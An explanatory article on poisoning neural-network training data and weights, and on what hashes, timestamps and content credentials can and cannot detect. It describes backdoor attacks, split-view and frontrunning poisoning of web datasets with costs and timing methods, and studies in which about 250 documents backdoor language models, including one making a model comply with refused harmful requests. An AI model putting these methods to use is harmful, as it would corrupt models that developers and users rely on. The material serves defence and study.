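# Data poisoning and model poisoning of neural networks, and what integrity verification can detect

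## How training data and weights are poisoned, and what a timestamp proves

In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with the examples or labels from which a neural network learns, so that the finished network misbehaves. In model poisoning, the attacker corrupts the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted software that recognised computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Attacks outside the laboratory are harder to mount because the attacker needs some control over training, but they happen. In 2016 Twitter users poisoned Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations, in less than a day. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its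 spam filter in their favour.

Integrity verification developed separately, out of the need to show that a contract, a notebook or a piece of software has not changed. Its tools are hashes, digital signatures and timestamps, which a developer can also use to certify a dataset or a set of weights as it stood at a given moment. Whether a certificate for a finished model can reveal earlier poisoning depends on what training leaves behind in the weights and what the certificate includes.

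### From data to weights

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. It passes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, through layers of multiplication and addition to produce an output, such as a score for each of the labels "cat", "dog" and "truck". The weights set how strongly each unit in one layer influences the units in the next. They usually start at random values, and training then adjusts them.

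Training needs examples with right answers. For an image classifier the right answer is a label; for a language model it is the next word of a text. The training program draws a small batch of examples, runs the network on them and computes the loss, a single number that is large when the outputs are far from the right answers. It then works out the gradient, which is the direction in which a change of weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves every weight a little the opposite way:

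new weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss on this batch

Here η is a small number, the learning rate. The program repeats the step with fresh batches, often many thousands of times.

Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, a paper from Germany's federal office for information security, puts this in a compact form. Call one training step T. It takes the current network and a batch of data, and returns a slightly different network:

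f₁ = T(f₀, D₀), f₂ = T(f₁, D₁), and so on up to fₖ = T(fₖ₋₁, Dₖ₋₁)

Anyone who has the starting weights, the batches in order, the settings and the random seeds can recompute fₖ. But someone who has only fₖ generally cannot reliably infer what happened during training, because every step changes the same set of weights and the final values do not record each change separately. T processes a poisoned batch exactly as it does a clean one. Berghoff argues that testing the finished network is not much help either, because there are so many possible inputs that ordinary tests will very probably miss the few that a careful attacker's poison affects.

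### The attacks

An attacker can get at this chain through the examples, their labels, the code that runs T, the starting weights or the finished weights.

In label flipping, the crudest method, the attacker changes some of the training labels but leaves the examples alone. Dahme (2025), in *Poisoned Acoustics*, tested this on a small network that identifies vehicles by sound, using about 9,600 recordings from Melbourne intersections in six classes. Relabelling 48 truck recordings as cars, 0.5% of the data, made the network classify 95.7% of test trucks as cars, averaged over three training runs. Overall accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Dahme explains that total failure on one class can lower overall accuracy by at most that class's share of the data, and trucks were only 2.7% of the recordings.

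That arithmetic is more reliable than the experiment. Those 48 recordings were about a quarter of all the trucks in the training data, so the figure of half a percent makes the poisoning seem smaller than it was. Cars made up 84.4% of the recordings, so a program that always answered "car" would have scored nearly as well as the network did. If the clean network had been good at recognizing trucks, losing almost all of them should have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but accuracy did not change. The clean network was probably already getting many trucks wrong in some other way. Even so, a single accuracy figure can hide the failure of a rare class. A table of errors by class would have revealed this failure immediately, as Dahme acknowledges.

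Attackers often cannot control how training data is labelled. Makers of malware detectors, for example, collect files that anyone may submit but label them with their own antivirus tools. Clean-label poisoning works without changing the labels. In one version, feature collision, the attacker slightly alters the pixels of a dog photograph until the network's internal representation of it nearly matches that of a particular cat photograph. The altered photograph still looks like a dog to a human, so "dog" is the correct label, and a search of the dataset for wrong labels would not find it. Training on it shifts that region of the network's internal space towards "dog", so the network classifies the chosen cat as a dog too. Vassilev and colleagues describe such targeted attacks, which change the answer on only a few chosen inputs, as "notoriously challenging to defend against".

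A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. BadNets (2017), the first attack of this type, added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels to a class of the attacker's choice. The network learned to associate the patch with that class. It still classified ordinary images correctly, but put almost any image with the patch in the attacker's class. Later researchers used sunglasses and earrings as triggers against face recognition, and others hid triggers in sound and in the wording of sentences. A backdoor requires more of the attacker than other poisoning, because someone has to corrupt the training data and later supply an input with the trigger, but it lets the attacker choose when the network fails.

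The trigger has to change the network's output, though. In a second experiment, Dahme stamped a 12-by-12-pixel white square on the spectrograms (pictures of the sound) of the relabelled trucks. The resulting network misread 94.87% of trucks with the square and 94.87% of trucks without it. The attack amounted to label flipping, because so few clean trucks were left in the training data that the network did not learn to rely on the square.

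Some attackers want to make the whole model useless. In an early attack on spam filters, researchers planted training emails that were marked as spam but full of words common in legitimate mail, and the filter began discarding legitimate messages. Flipping labels at random can do similar damage, but it may require flipping a large share of them. Developers are more likely to notice this kind of attack than the others in this section because the model does worse on standard performance measures.

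Other attacks target the weights themselves. Vassilev and colleagues use "model poisoning" for three situations. First, an attacker may modify a finished network. In the TrojNN attack, for example, the attacker works out a suitable trigger from the trained network and then retrains the network to respond to it. Second, in federated learning, where many clients train copies of a model on their own data and send weight updates to a central server, an attacker may take part and send malicious updates. Third, a supplier may deliver an already corrupt component that the buyer then builds on. Some supply-chain attacks don't fit well under either "data" or "weights". The Dropout Attack manipulates a training program's random choices of which units to switch off at each step, which lowers accuracy on classes the attacker chooses, even if the dataset is clean.

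### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act uses "model poisoning" only in the supplier's sense. Article 15(5) requires providers of high-risk AI systems to take measures, "where appropriate", against attacks specific to AI. The European Commission's *Article 15* page describes data poisoning as manipulating "the training data set" and model poisoning as manipulating "pre-trained components used in training". On a literal reading, neither a malicious federated update nor an edit to finished weights is model poisoning. The Act probably still covers both, because the same paragraph begins with a general duty of resilience against outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's outputs or performance. The article does not require hashing, signing or any other particular technique.

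The duty also does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use (Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as hiring and credit scoring) and 2 August 2028 for those that count as high-risk under EU product-safety law (Annex I). The reason given is that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page reproduces the operative text, which contains two further changes. A system on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A high-risk system that meets the conditions of Article 12(1) of the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's general law on the security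 of digital products, also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements of Article 15.

### Hashes, signatures and timestamps

A digital file is easy to alter without leaving a trace on the disk, unlike a laboratory notebook with sewn-in, numbered pages. *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991) therefore proposes time-stamping the data itself rather than the medium. It starts with a deliberately naive scheme, a digital safe-deposit box, in which a client sends a document to a service that records the time and keeps a copy. Anyone who later doubts the document can compare it with the copy. The scheme works, but the service can read every document, has to store them all, may lose or corrupt them, and may conspire with a client to lie about the date. The paper then removes these faults in turn.

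A hash function deals with privacy and storage. It turns a file of any length, even several hundred gigabytes of weights, into a short string of fixed length, 256 bits in the widely used SHA-256. It is quick to compute, and nobody can feasibly find two different files with the same hash. If a single bit of the file changes, the hash changes completely. The client sends only the hash, so the service never sees the document.

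A digital signature protects against carelessness by the timestamping service. A signer uses a private key to sign a string of bits, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the private key's holder signed exactly that string. The service adds the date and time to the client's hash, signs the two together and sends the result to the client. The client can immediately check that the hash and time are correct, and the service no longer needs to keep records.

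That leaves dishonesty, since a service can perfectly well sign a false date. Haber and Stornetta's remedy was to link each certificate to the one before. The nth certificate is

Cₙ = (n, tₙ, IDₙ, yₙ, Lₙ), where Lₙ = (tₙ₋₁, IDₙ₋₁, yₙ₋₁, H(Lₙ₋₁))

Here tₙ is the time, IDₙ the client's number and yₙ the hash of the client's document. The link Lₙ repeats the previous client's details and adds a hash of the previous link. The service could back-date a document only by inserting its hash into certificates that other clients already hold, and could post-date one only if it had hashes from requests that have not yet arrived. The only remaining fraud is to fabricate a chain so long that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it.

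They also described a version without a central service. A pseudorandom generator seeded with the document's hash picks k other clients who must sign. If a fraction ε of all clients are corruptible, a forger needs on average (1/ε)ᵏ attempts to draw only corruptible clients. Even if 90% of clients were corruptible, a forger would need more than 10²² attempts on average when 500 signatures are required.

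The internet standard for timestamps, RFC 3161, goes back to a trusted service. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, specify the exchange, which for a file of model weights would run as follows:

1. The developer hashes the file and sends the hash to a time-stamping authority, along with the name of the hash algorithm. A random number can go with the request, so that nobody can pass off an old reply as a new one.
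2. The authority checks that it recognises the algorithm and that the hash has the right length. The standard forbids it to examine the hash in any other way.
3. The authority adds the time and a unique serial number, signs everything with a key that it reserves for this purpose, and returns the signed token.
4. The developer checks the signature, the hash and the time or random number, and stores the token with the file.
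5. Anyone who later wants to verify the file hashes it again, compares the result with the hash in the token, and checks the authority's signature.

If the last step succeeds and the authority's clock and key are trustworthy, the file existed no later than time t. Because the hashes match, it hasn't changed since then. If the hashes differ, the file has changed, but the mismatch doesn't show whether an attacker, a faulty disk or a routine update changed it. In a system that retrains constantly, as Gmail's spam filter did, every legitimate update causes a mismatch.

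When time can pass between making a document and stamping it, the stamp sets only the latest possible creation date. Haber and Stornetta therefore advised treating it purely as evidence that the document "has not been back-dated". A year later, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) added that to show a document was made after some moment, its maker has to include an event that nobody could have predicted beforehand, such as a day's stock prices. With both bounds, a verifier knows when a file was created, but not how. To tie the stamp more closely to the act of creation, Haber and Stornetta suggested making stamping part of it, as in a telephone switch that cannot process a call without linking information from the previous one. A developer who stamps the weights at intervals during training is doing something similar.

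### Why a pass does not change the odds

The argument against relying on a certificate for a finished model is short enough to write out in full. Suppose a developer submits a weights file M. The authority signs the pair (h, t), where h = H(M) and t is the time; call the signature σ. Later a verifier receives a file M′, supposedly the same one, and computes

V(M′, h, t, σ) = accept, if H(M′) = h and σ is a valid signature on (h, t); otherwise reject

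Nothing else enters into V. The training data do not, nor the order of the batches, nor the way the model behaves on any input. Now suppose that an attacker poisoned the model before t, that the developer stamped it in good faith, and that nobody has touched it since. Then M′ is M, the hashes agree, the signature is valid, and V accepts. If the model was clean, V accepts for the same reasons. With P standing for "someone poisoned this model before t":

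Pr(V accepts | P) = Pr(V accepts | not P) = 1

In practice both probabilities are slightly below 1, because disks fail and signing keys expire, but these failures are equally likely for clean and poisoned models. The ratio of the two probabilities, called the likelihood ratio, is therefore 1. By Bayes' theorem, the odds on P after seeing the result are the odds before multiplied by this ratio, so the result leaves them unchanged.

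Take a buyer who thinks that 5% of models of a certain kind carry poison from before their timestamps. The buyer verifies one of them, and it passes. The probability of poison is now

(0.05 × 1) / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.05

If 50 of a thousand models are poisoned and all thousand pass the timestamp check, a buyer who keeps only the models that pass keeps all 50 poisoned ones. A second authority's timestamp or a longer hash would not help, because poisoned and clean models would still pass at the same rate.

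Suppose the buyer also thinks there is a 5% chance that someone altered the file after it was stamped at time t. An altered file passes the check only if it has the same hash as the original, and nobody can feasibly produce such a file. A pass therefore reduces that 5% to practically zero. Because the check works so well against tampering after t, it is easy to overlook that it can't detect poisoning that happened earlier.

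A certificate may be some evidence that a model is clean, because developers who seek timestamps may be more careful than others. If poisoning affects 3% of the models whose makers seek certificates, against 5% of all models, the buyer should start from 3%. But the lower figure comes from the developer's decision to seek a certificate, and the verification itself still leaves the odds of poisoning unchanged. The decision is also weak evidence, because an attacker can poison the data upstream without the developer's knowledge, and a careful developer may then seek a certificate for a poisoned model.

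### What could break the tie

To shift the probability, a verifier needs something that tends to come out differently for poisoned models than for clean ones.

Inspecting the model is the most direct option. Suppose a scanner passes 95% of clean models and 30% of poisoned ones (the figures are invented). The likelihood ratio of a pass is then 0.30/0.95, about 0.32, so a pass lowers the buyer's probability that the model is poisoned from 5% to 1.6%. Vassilev and colleagues describe a real approach to scanning, which is to train thousands of models, some with backdoors and some without, and then train a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Most such tools assume a trigger with a fixed pattern, but an attacker can use other kinds.

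It would also help to limit what poison can do, which doesn't require finding it. A robustness certificate is a mathematical proof that corrupting up to a stated number of training examples cannot change a given prediction. It does not show whether the data contains any poison. This differs from the certificates described so far, such as a timestamped hash, which is a state certificate. The hash shows that a file existed by a certain time, and it is equally valid for a model that is easily fooled.

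Berghoff proposes that developers keep a record of the training under a signed hash, so that a verifier can rerun the steps from f₀ and check whether they lead to fₖ. This would catch a developer who trained on one dataset and claimed another. But if the declared data were poisoned, the rerun would reproduce the poisoned model exactly and the model would pass the check. Berghoff states that someone still has to examine the data.

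The last possibility is an earlier state the verifier has reason to trust, such as a hash of the dataset taken before the attacker had access. Dahme recommends hashing and signing the output of every stage of preparation, including the labels, so that a single flipped label changes the hash and the training program stops before it loads any data. This works against someone who alters the label file after signing. But if the company that supplied the labels had already relabeled 48 trucks as cars, the signed hash would cover those false labels too, and training would go ahead.

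## Two poisoning attacks on web datasets and what hashing does about each

A company that keeps its training data on its own disks can hash it at any time. Large public image datasets are harder to protect because their maintainers do not distribute the images. Copies would take up too much storage and could breach privacy or copyright. LAION-400M, for example, is a table of about 408 million web addresses, each with a caption, and every user has to download the images from the original websites. Text datasets often start instead from a snapshot, a copy of a whole site such as Wikipedia that its operator makes on a certain date and releases publicly.

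Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues described an attack on each kind in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). They assumed that the attacker has little money and no inside help, and cannot add addresses to the list or change the captions.

### Split-view poisoning

The addresses in the table stay the same, but the websites behind them can change. Domain names are leased, and when the holder stops paying, anyone can take the name over. The new owner can then serve any picture from the listed addresses, and everyone who later downloads the dataset receives that picture. This attack is called split-view poisoning because the maintainer saw one version of the data and the user gets another.

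Carlini and colleagues checked ten datasets for expired domains. They looked up every domain from two data centres in both May and August 2022, and counted it as expired only if all four lookups failed. In LAION-400M, expired domains hosted 0.71% of the images. At July 2023 prices, 60 dollars a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M or of COYO-700M, a similar table with 747 million entries. Older datasets were more exposed. In PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, expired domains hosted 6.48% of the images. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, 1,000 dollars would have bought control of 0.1% of it, because its makers had spent nearly a year collecting it and some domains had lapsed in the meantime.

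The attack only affects people who download after the takeover. To count them, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests for a year, returning an error message instead of a picture. They ignored any computer that requested fewer than 90% of a dataset's images on those domains, which excluded most ordinary web crawlers. That still left over 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned.

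They then tested what so little poison would do to a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with captions and can label a new picture by finding the closest text. An attacker cannot rewrite captions, so the researchers looked for ones that already contained the right word. For the label "apple", they took 1,000 listed images that had captions mentioning apples and were hosted on domains an attacker could buy. In their own copy of LAION-400M, they replaced all 1,000 with one unrelated picture to teach the model to call that picture an apple. The attack worked for 60% of the pictures they tried. In a second test, they paired harmless pictures with captions that LAION had marked as unsafe, and the safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion then flagged at least 90% of those pictures.

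A thousand images is 0.00025% of the dataset. The test was small, though, with ten pictures for each attack, so 60% means six pictures. All twenty were tested in a single training run, which therefore contained 20,000 poisoned images, or about 0.005% of the data. The captions also had to fit, so the researchers allowed themselves up to $1,000 worth of domains per test, which is more than $60 but still a small sum.

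### Frontrunning poisoning

Wikipedia forbids developers from crawling its live pages and instead publishes snapshots for them, on the 1st and 20th of each month for the English edition. Moderators often undo vandalism within minutes, but a snapshot permanently keeps any malicious edit that is live when the snapshot software copies the article. An attacker who knows when an article will be copied can make the edit just beforehand, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning.

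The moment turns out to be fairly easy to predict. The software copies articles in order of their ID numbers, in several parallel jobs, and takes nearly a day. Its pace hardly varies from one snapshot to the next, so for article i

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ,prev − t₀,prev)

where t₀ is the start of the current snapshot, which Wikimedia announces live, and "prev" marks the same times for the previous one. Nobody publishes tᵢ,prev, but the edit history gives it away. It must lie between the last edit that made it into the previous snapshot and the first one that missed it, and the edits to neighbouring articles narrow the gap further. Most predictions were right to within about 30 minutes.

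An edit that comes too late misses the snapshot, and one that comes too early may not survive until then. In 18 months of edit history, about 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. Carlini and colleagues combined the two risks into the expected share of edits that succeed if the attacker shifts every edit by the same amount a from its predicted time:

A(a) = average over all articles of (1 − chance of reversion before the snapshot) × (1 if the edit is certainly in time, otherwise 0)

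The best choice of a gives 6.5%. Of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than the English one, and the median was 8.2%.

*AI Data Security* (2025), joint guidance on protecting training data from the US National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and partner agencies in Australia, New Zealand and Britain, repeats the English figure as "as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia". Carlini and colleagues meant it as a low estimate. They counted every doubtful case as a failure and allowed only one attempt per article. But Wikipedia would block the accounts of any attacker who tried to edit millions of articles in a day. The figure is best read as the chance, about one in fifteen, that one well-timed edit to an average article gets into the snapshot. An attacker interested in only a few articles can make repeated attempts.

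### What a hash at collection does

The remedy for split-view poisoning is to hash every image. When the maintainer first collects image x, at time t, the maintainer publishes h = H(x) next to its address, with SHA-256 as the hash function H. A user who later receives x′ from that address computes H(x′) and throws the image away unless the result equals h. The two attacks differ in the order of events:

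- **Split-view:** the maintainer collects and hashes the image; the attacker replaces it; the user downloads the replacement.
- **Frontrunning:** the attacker edits the article; the curator takes the snapshot and hashes it; a moderator reverts the edit on the live site; the user downloads the snapshot.

In split-view poisoning, every replaced image fails the check because its hash differs from the original's. In frontrunning, the curator computes the hash from text that already contains the malicious edit, so every faithful copy of that snapshot passes, and a version with the edit removed would fail.

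Hashes protect only against changes made after the maintainer computes them, which may be well after the dataset's nominal date. If the makers of COYO-700M had waited until release day to download and hash the images, the hashes would have covered anything that new owners of the lapsed domains were serving by then. Hashes that a maintainer adds years later from a fresh download have the same weakness. The maintainer also has to be honest, since a corrupt one could publish hashes of poisoned images or give different lists to different users. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of the lists, which would expose a maintainer who gave out different ones.

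The programme committee of the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy accepted the paper but objected that the attack works only where standard integrity protection is missing. The researchers agreed, and replied that this protection was missing from every large dataset of the past decade. They should have agreed only in part, because the objection is correct for split-view poisoning but not for frontrunning, which works just as well on a snapshot that has hashes.

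### The price of checking

Websites routinely resize, crop and recompress their images, which changes the hashes. Carlini and colleagues still had the original files of Conceptual Captions 3M, a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million captioned web images. When they downloaded it again in 2023, 2.9 million images were still online, but only 1.1 million had hashes that matched the originals. A user who accepted only images with matching hashes would lose two thirds of the dataset.

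Almost none of the 1.8 million changed images can have been poison. The researchers searched the same dataset for domains that hosted more than ten images, had changed owners and had started to serve different pictures. They found one, whose new owner answered every request with an advertisement. A replaced image always fails the hash check, but so did about 62% of the images still online, so a mismatch multiplies the odds of poison by only about 1.6.

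A perceptual hash would save more of the data, because it gives similar fingerprints to pictures that look alike. COYO-700M came with one. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned picture until its perceptual hash matches the original's, so perceptual hashing gives up most of the security. After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack to them, the makers of LAION-400M published cryptographic hashes but left checking optional. The researchers explained that checking was optional because "many people prefer a high accuracy model to a secure one".

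### Timing defences

Carlini and colleagues propose countering frontrunning by forcing the attacker to keep the malicious edit in place for longer. One way is to copy the articles in random order, so that the attacker knows only that the software will reach the article sometime within, say, 24 hours. Moderators of the English Wikipedia take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so an edit would be live for about 2.5/24 of that period, and the snapshot would miss it roughly 90% of the time. Attackers with many accounts would do better because they could restore an edit after each reversion.

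This leaves a success rate of about 10%. That is higher than the 6.5% estimated for an attack on Wikipedia as it is, but random order does not really help the attacker. The 6.5% is a deliberate underestimate and the 10% is a rough average, so comparing them does not show how much Wikipedia would gain from random order.

The other proposal is to delay publication. The curator copies an article, holds the copy for about a day, applies any corrections that trusted moderators make in that time, and then publishes it. Judging by English Wikipedia's record, waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism that moderators catch from 50% to 90%. The curator should hash the text after the corrections, since an earlier hash would not match the corrected version.

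Neither defence stops every attack. Attackers can choose articles that few people watch, or languages with few moderators. And if an edit looks correct to a human reader but affects a model, no moderator will revert it, however long the curator waits.

### C2PA's claim about dataset hashes

C2PA, an industry coalition, maintains a standard for Content Credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and history. Its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* states that users can compare a dataset with the hash in its credential to confirm that the data "has not been modified by a data poisoning attack".

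That is true only of changes after the signing. If a Wikipedia snapshot already contains a frontrun edit when it is given a credential, the hash matches, the signature is valid, and a user who trusts the guidance would conclude that no poisoning attack had touched the data. C2PA's definition of data poisoning covers adding malicious data to a training set as well as modifying existing data, without restricting when either happens. The guidance also calls the predictions of a model trained on data and software with credentials "secure", which does not follow either.

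For image lists, the claim also depends on what the hash covers. A credential for the LAION-400M table alone would protect the addresses and captions but leave the images open to split-view poisoning. For LAION-5B, the larger successor to LAION-400M, LAION once published hashes that covered only the text of each address and caption. C2PA's guidance includes a suitable tool, the "collection data hash", which lists every file with its own hash. The guidance also recommends separate credentials for the training, test and evaluation parts of a dataset, because an attacker can do damage by moving examples between them.

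The NSA and its partners recommend Content Credentials too, but warn that these alone do not show whether content is true. They also want curators to certify, as far as they can, that a dataset was free of malicious material when it was released, which curators can only do by examining the data.

### Who publishes hashes, and who checks them

| Dataset | Cryptographic hashes of the images |
|---|---|
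| PubFig, FaceScrub | Yes, before the attack became known |
| Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M, LAION-400M, the three parts of LAION-5B | Yes, added after Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers |
| COYO-700M | No, only a perceptual hash |
| MMC4, RefinedWeb, OBELISC (2023) | No, although they came out after the warning |
| CommonPool (2023) | Yes, from the start |

CommonPool is the largest of these, with 12.8 billion image addresses. *DataComp* (2023), which introduced CommonPool, describes its column of SHA-256 hashes as a "Safeguard for data poisoning". The safeguard matters because anyone who wants the dataset still has to scrape the images from the web, as *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) explains.

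Published hashes protect only users who check them. Carlini and colleagues found that only one of the six most popular download scripts for PubFig could check hashes, and only one of the six for FaceScrub. For the larger datasets, most people use img2dataset, which accounted for about three quarters of the requests to the researchers' domains. The researchers added a checking option to it. According to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, as it stood in October 2026, the program computes the SHA-256 hash of every image by default but compares it with the published one only if the user switches on a separate setting. The default settings therefore record the hashes of any poisoned images without detecting that the images have changed.

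The page's example of enabling the check uses MD5, an old hash function for which anyone can now make two different files with the same hash. An attacker who merely buys an expired domain can't exploit this, because it is still infeasible to make a file that matches the hash of someone else's image. But an attacker who supplied the original image could have prepared a harmless version and a poisoned version with the same hash.

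Small datasets can avoid the problem. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a dataset for training software to spot dog droppings, is available through file-sharing networks that use a hash of the data as its address. Changing the data changes the address, so users can confirm that they have the same version as a published experiment. They can't tell from the hash whether the labels in that version are correct.

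### Poison that is already there when the crawler arrives

Wikipedia supplied over 75% of the words used to train BERT, a 2018 language model. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* that it makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent training dataset. Nearly all the rest comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The NSA and its partners warn that such crawls have no original, curated version to attach hashes to. Common Crawl records hashes of the pages it stores, but nobody reviews the pages first, so a hash shows only what the website served on the day of the crawl.

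Graf and colleagues studied public comments as a way to poison web datasets. They found comment sections on 3.4% of pages in a late-2025 crawl. In simulations, 71.9% of the comments they inserted survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5% of those pages then passed the filters developers use to remove junk. Multiplying these rates gives 0.13% of all pages, about twice Wikipedia's share.

At that rate, an attacker who tried pages at random would have to visit about 190,000 to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, roughly the number that has been enough to backdoor language models in experiments. Most of those pages would have no comment section. An attacker who skipped them would need to post about 6,300 comments, provided the sites accepted them and Common Crawl visited the pages afterwards. The attacker doesn't need an expired domain or careful timing, and the poison is in place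 before anyone can take a hash.

Graf and colleagues posted nothing on real websites, but other people have put poison into Common Crawl. Some website owners who object to AI companies collecting their pages now run software that feeds made-up text to crawlers. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*Anti-AI in the Wild*, 2026) checked eight web addresses where Reddit users said such software was running. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different generated documents from three of them. Most were gibberish from "tarpits", which waste a crawler's time with endless pages. Fourteen came from Poison Fountain, a service that produces plausible text and code with deliberate mistakes.

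The owners served this material when the crawler came, so it was neither split-view poisoning nor frontrunning. Carlini and colleagues searched Conceptual Captions 3M and LAION-400M in 2022 and found no sign of a malicious domain purchase, although the LAION-400M search was weaker because they did not have the original image files.

A blocklist of known bad hashes also fails against Poison Fountain, because the service generates new content for every request. Quality filters also let most of its code through. In a test on fresh output, 93.6% of the code passed the filters of StarCoder2, a dataset of program code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. Human reviewers found errors in two thirds of the Poison Fountain code they read.

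One tarpit page from 2025 ended up in FineWeb, a public training dataset built from Common Crawl. The page's timestamp in FineWeb matches Common Crawl's capture record to the second, which confirms its origin. The text is nonsense about the Red Sox, the Dutch and the population of Las Vegas.

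## Language models backdoored with 250 documents

During pretraining, the longest stage in building a language model, the model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, mostly from the web. Researchers studying attacks on this stage used to assume that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%. Large models would then be hard to poison, because developers train them on more text, and 0.1% of it can be hundreds of thousands of documents.

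*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) instead held the number of poisoned documents fixed and increased the amount of clean text. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. The figure of 250 documents comes from their result.

### Seventy-two training runs

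The team trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch. The standard amount of training text was about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per weight, a common rule for making good use of a computing budget. That came to 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each dataset at random positions. They also trained the two smaller models on half and on double the standard amount of text. They ran each of the 24 resulting combinations three times with different random seeds.

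The poison taught the model to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase and to write normally otherwise. Anthropic explains in its summary that someone could put such a phrase on a website to make models useless whenever they read it. The researchers also chose this behaviour because they could measure it at any point during pretraining, whereas a backdoor that switches off refusals, for example, shows up only after the developer has taught the model to refuse.

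To test the backdoor, the researchers had each model continue 300 passages of ordinary text, with and without the trigger at the end, and compared the perplexity of the continuations. Perplexity is high when each token is hard to predict from the ones before it, as in gibberish. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was visibly damaged.

With 250 documents, the increase was over 200 at every model size by the end of training, but with 100 the attack failed at every size. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the smallest model's training data and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The backdoor was no weaker in the largest model than in the smallest, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text.

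In Anthropic's charts, the smallest model had the weakest backdoor at 250 documents. Its perplexity rose by about 240, compared with 400 or more for the others, and the effect appeared only in the last quarter of training. For that model, 250 was probably not far above the minimum. The 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models began to show the effect after training on about 100 to 125 poisoned documents, whether their dataset contained 250 or 500. Nobody trained a model on a total of 150, so the minimum could be anywhere between 100 and 250.

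### A backdoor that switches to German

Gibberish might be a special case, so Souly and colleagues tested a second behaviour on Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published code and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). They resumed training from the halfway checkpoint and added texts that switch from English to German after a trigger, varying the share of poisoned texts from 0.1% to 5%. Models trained on the same number of poisoned texts switched language at about the same rate, regardless of the share.

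They also poisoned checkpoints taken a quarter of the way, halfway and almost all the way through training. All three learned the switch after four fully poisoned batches, so the clean text a model had already been trained on did not protect it.

The four poisoned batches here held about 4,100 poisoned examples rather than 250, because a Pythia batch contains 1,024 texts. Packing them so tightly probably made the attack less efficient, since in the mixed runs the model needed more poisoned examples in total when each batch contained a higher concentration of them. The researchers suspect that a model has to take a certain number of training steps on poison, and each batch changes the weights only once, even if all its texts are poisoned.

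### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is a later, much smaller round of training that turns a text-prediction model into an assistant. Souly and colleagues used it to give Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, a backdoor that made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples needed.

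OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo gave the same result. For the German backdoor, success passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in all. The researchers fitted a formula to these runs, in which n is the size of the dataset and β the number of poisoned examples:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

According to this formula, an attacker needs about 17% more poisoned examples to reach 80% success with 100,000 examples than with 1,000. If the poisoned share had to stay constant, the attacker would need 100 times as many. The formula is only a rough description. It gives a threshold of 32 to 37 poisoned examples, well below the number needed in the experiments, and the researchers warn that other formulas would fit about as well.

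The learning rate mattered far more than the amount of clean data. At the highest rate tested, 20 poisoned examples were enough for 80% success, while a sixteenth of that rate required 90.

### Why the number matters more than the share

Extra clean data does little to protect a model because the trigger is a rare phrase that appears in almost no clean documents, so they teach the model almost nothing different about it. Practically all the documents that contain the trigger are the 250 poisoned ones, whether the whole dataset has ten million documents or ten billion. Each batch with poison in it moves the weights a little towards the backdoor, and the clean batches do little to move them back. Larger models also learn more from each example, which helps the attacker. This is the most likely explanation, although the experiments did not test it directly.

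Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied poison without a trigger by corrupting a share ε of the pretraining text and measuring how much worse the model became at ordinary language. Unlike a triggered backdoor, this kind of poison trains the model toward different predictions than the clean text does on the same kind of input. The relative increase in perplexity on clean text roughly followed Cεᵃ, where C and a depended on the size of the model and how long it had trained. Because the damage depends on the share of text corrupted, an attacker who wants to do general damage probably has to add more poisoned text as the dataset grows.

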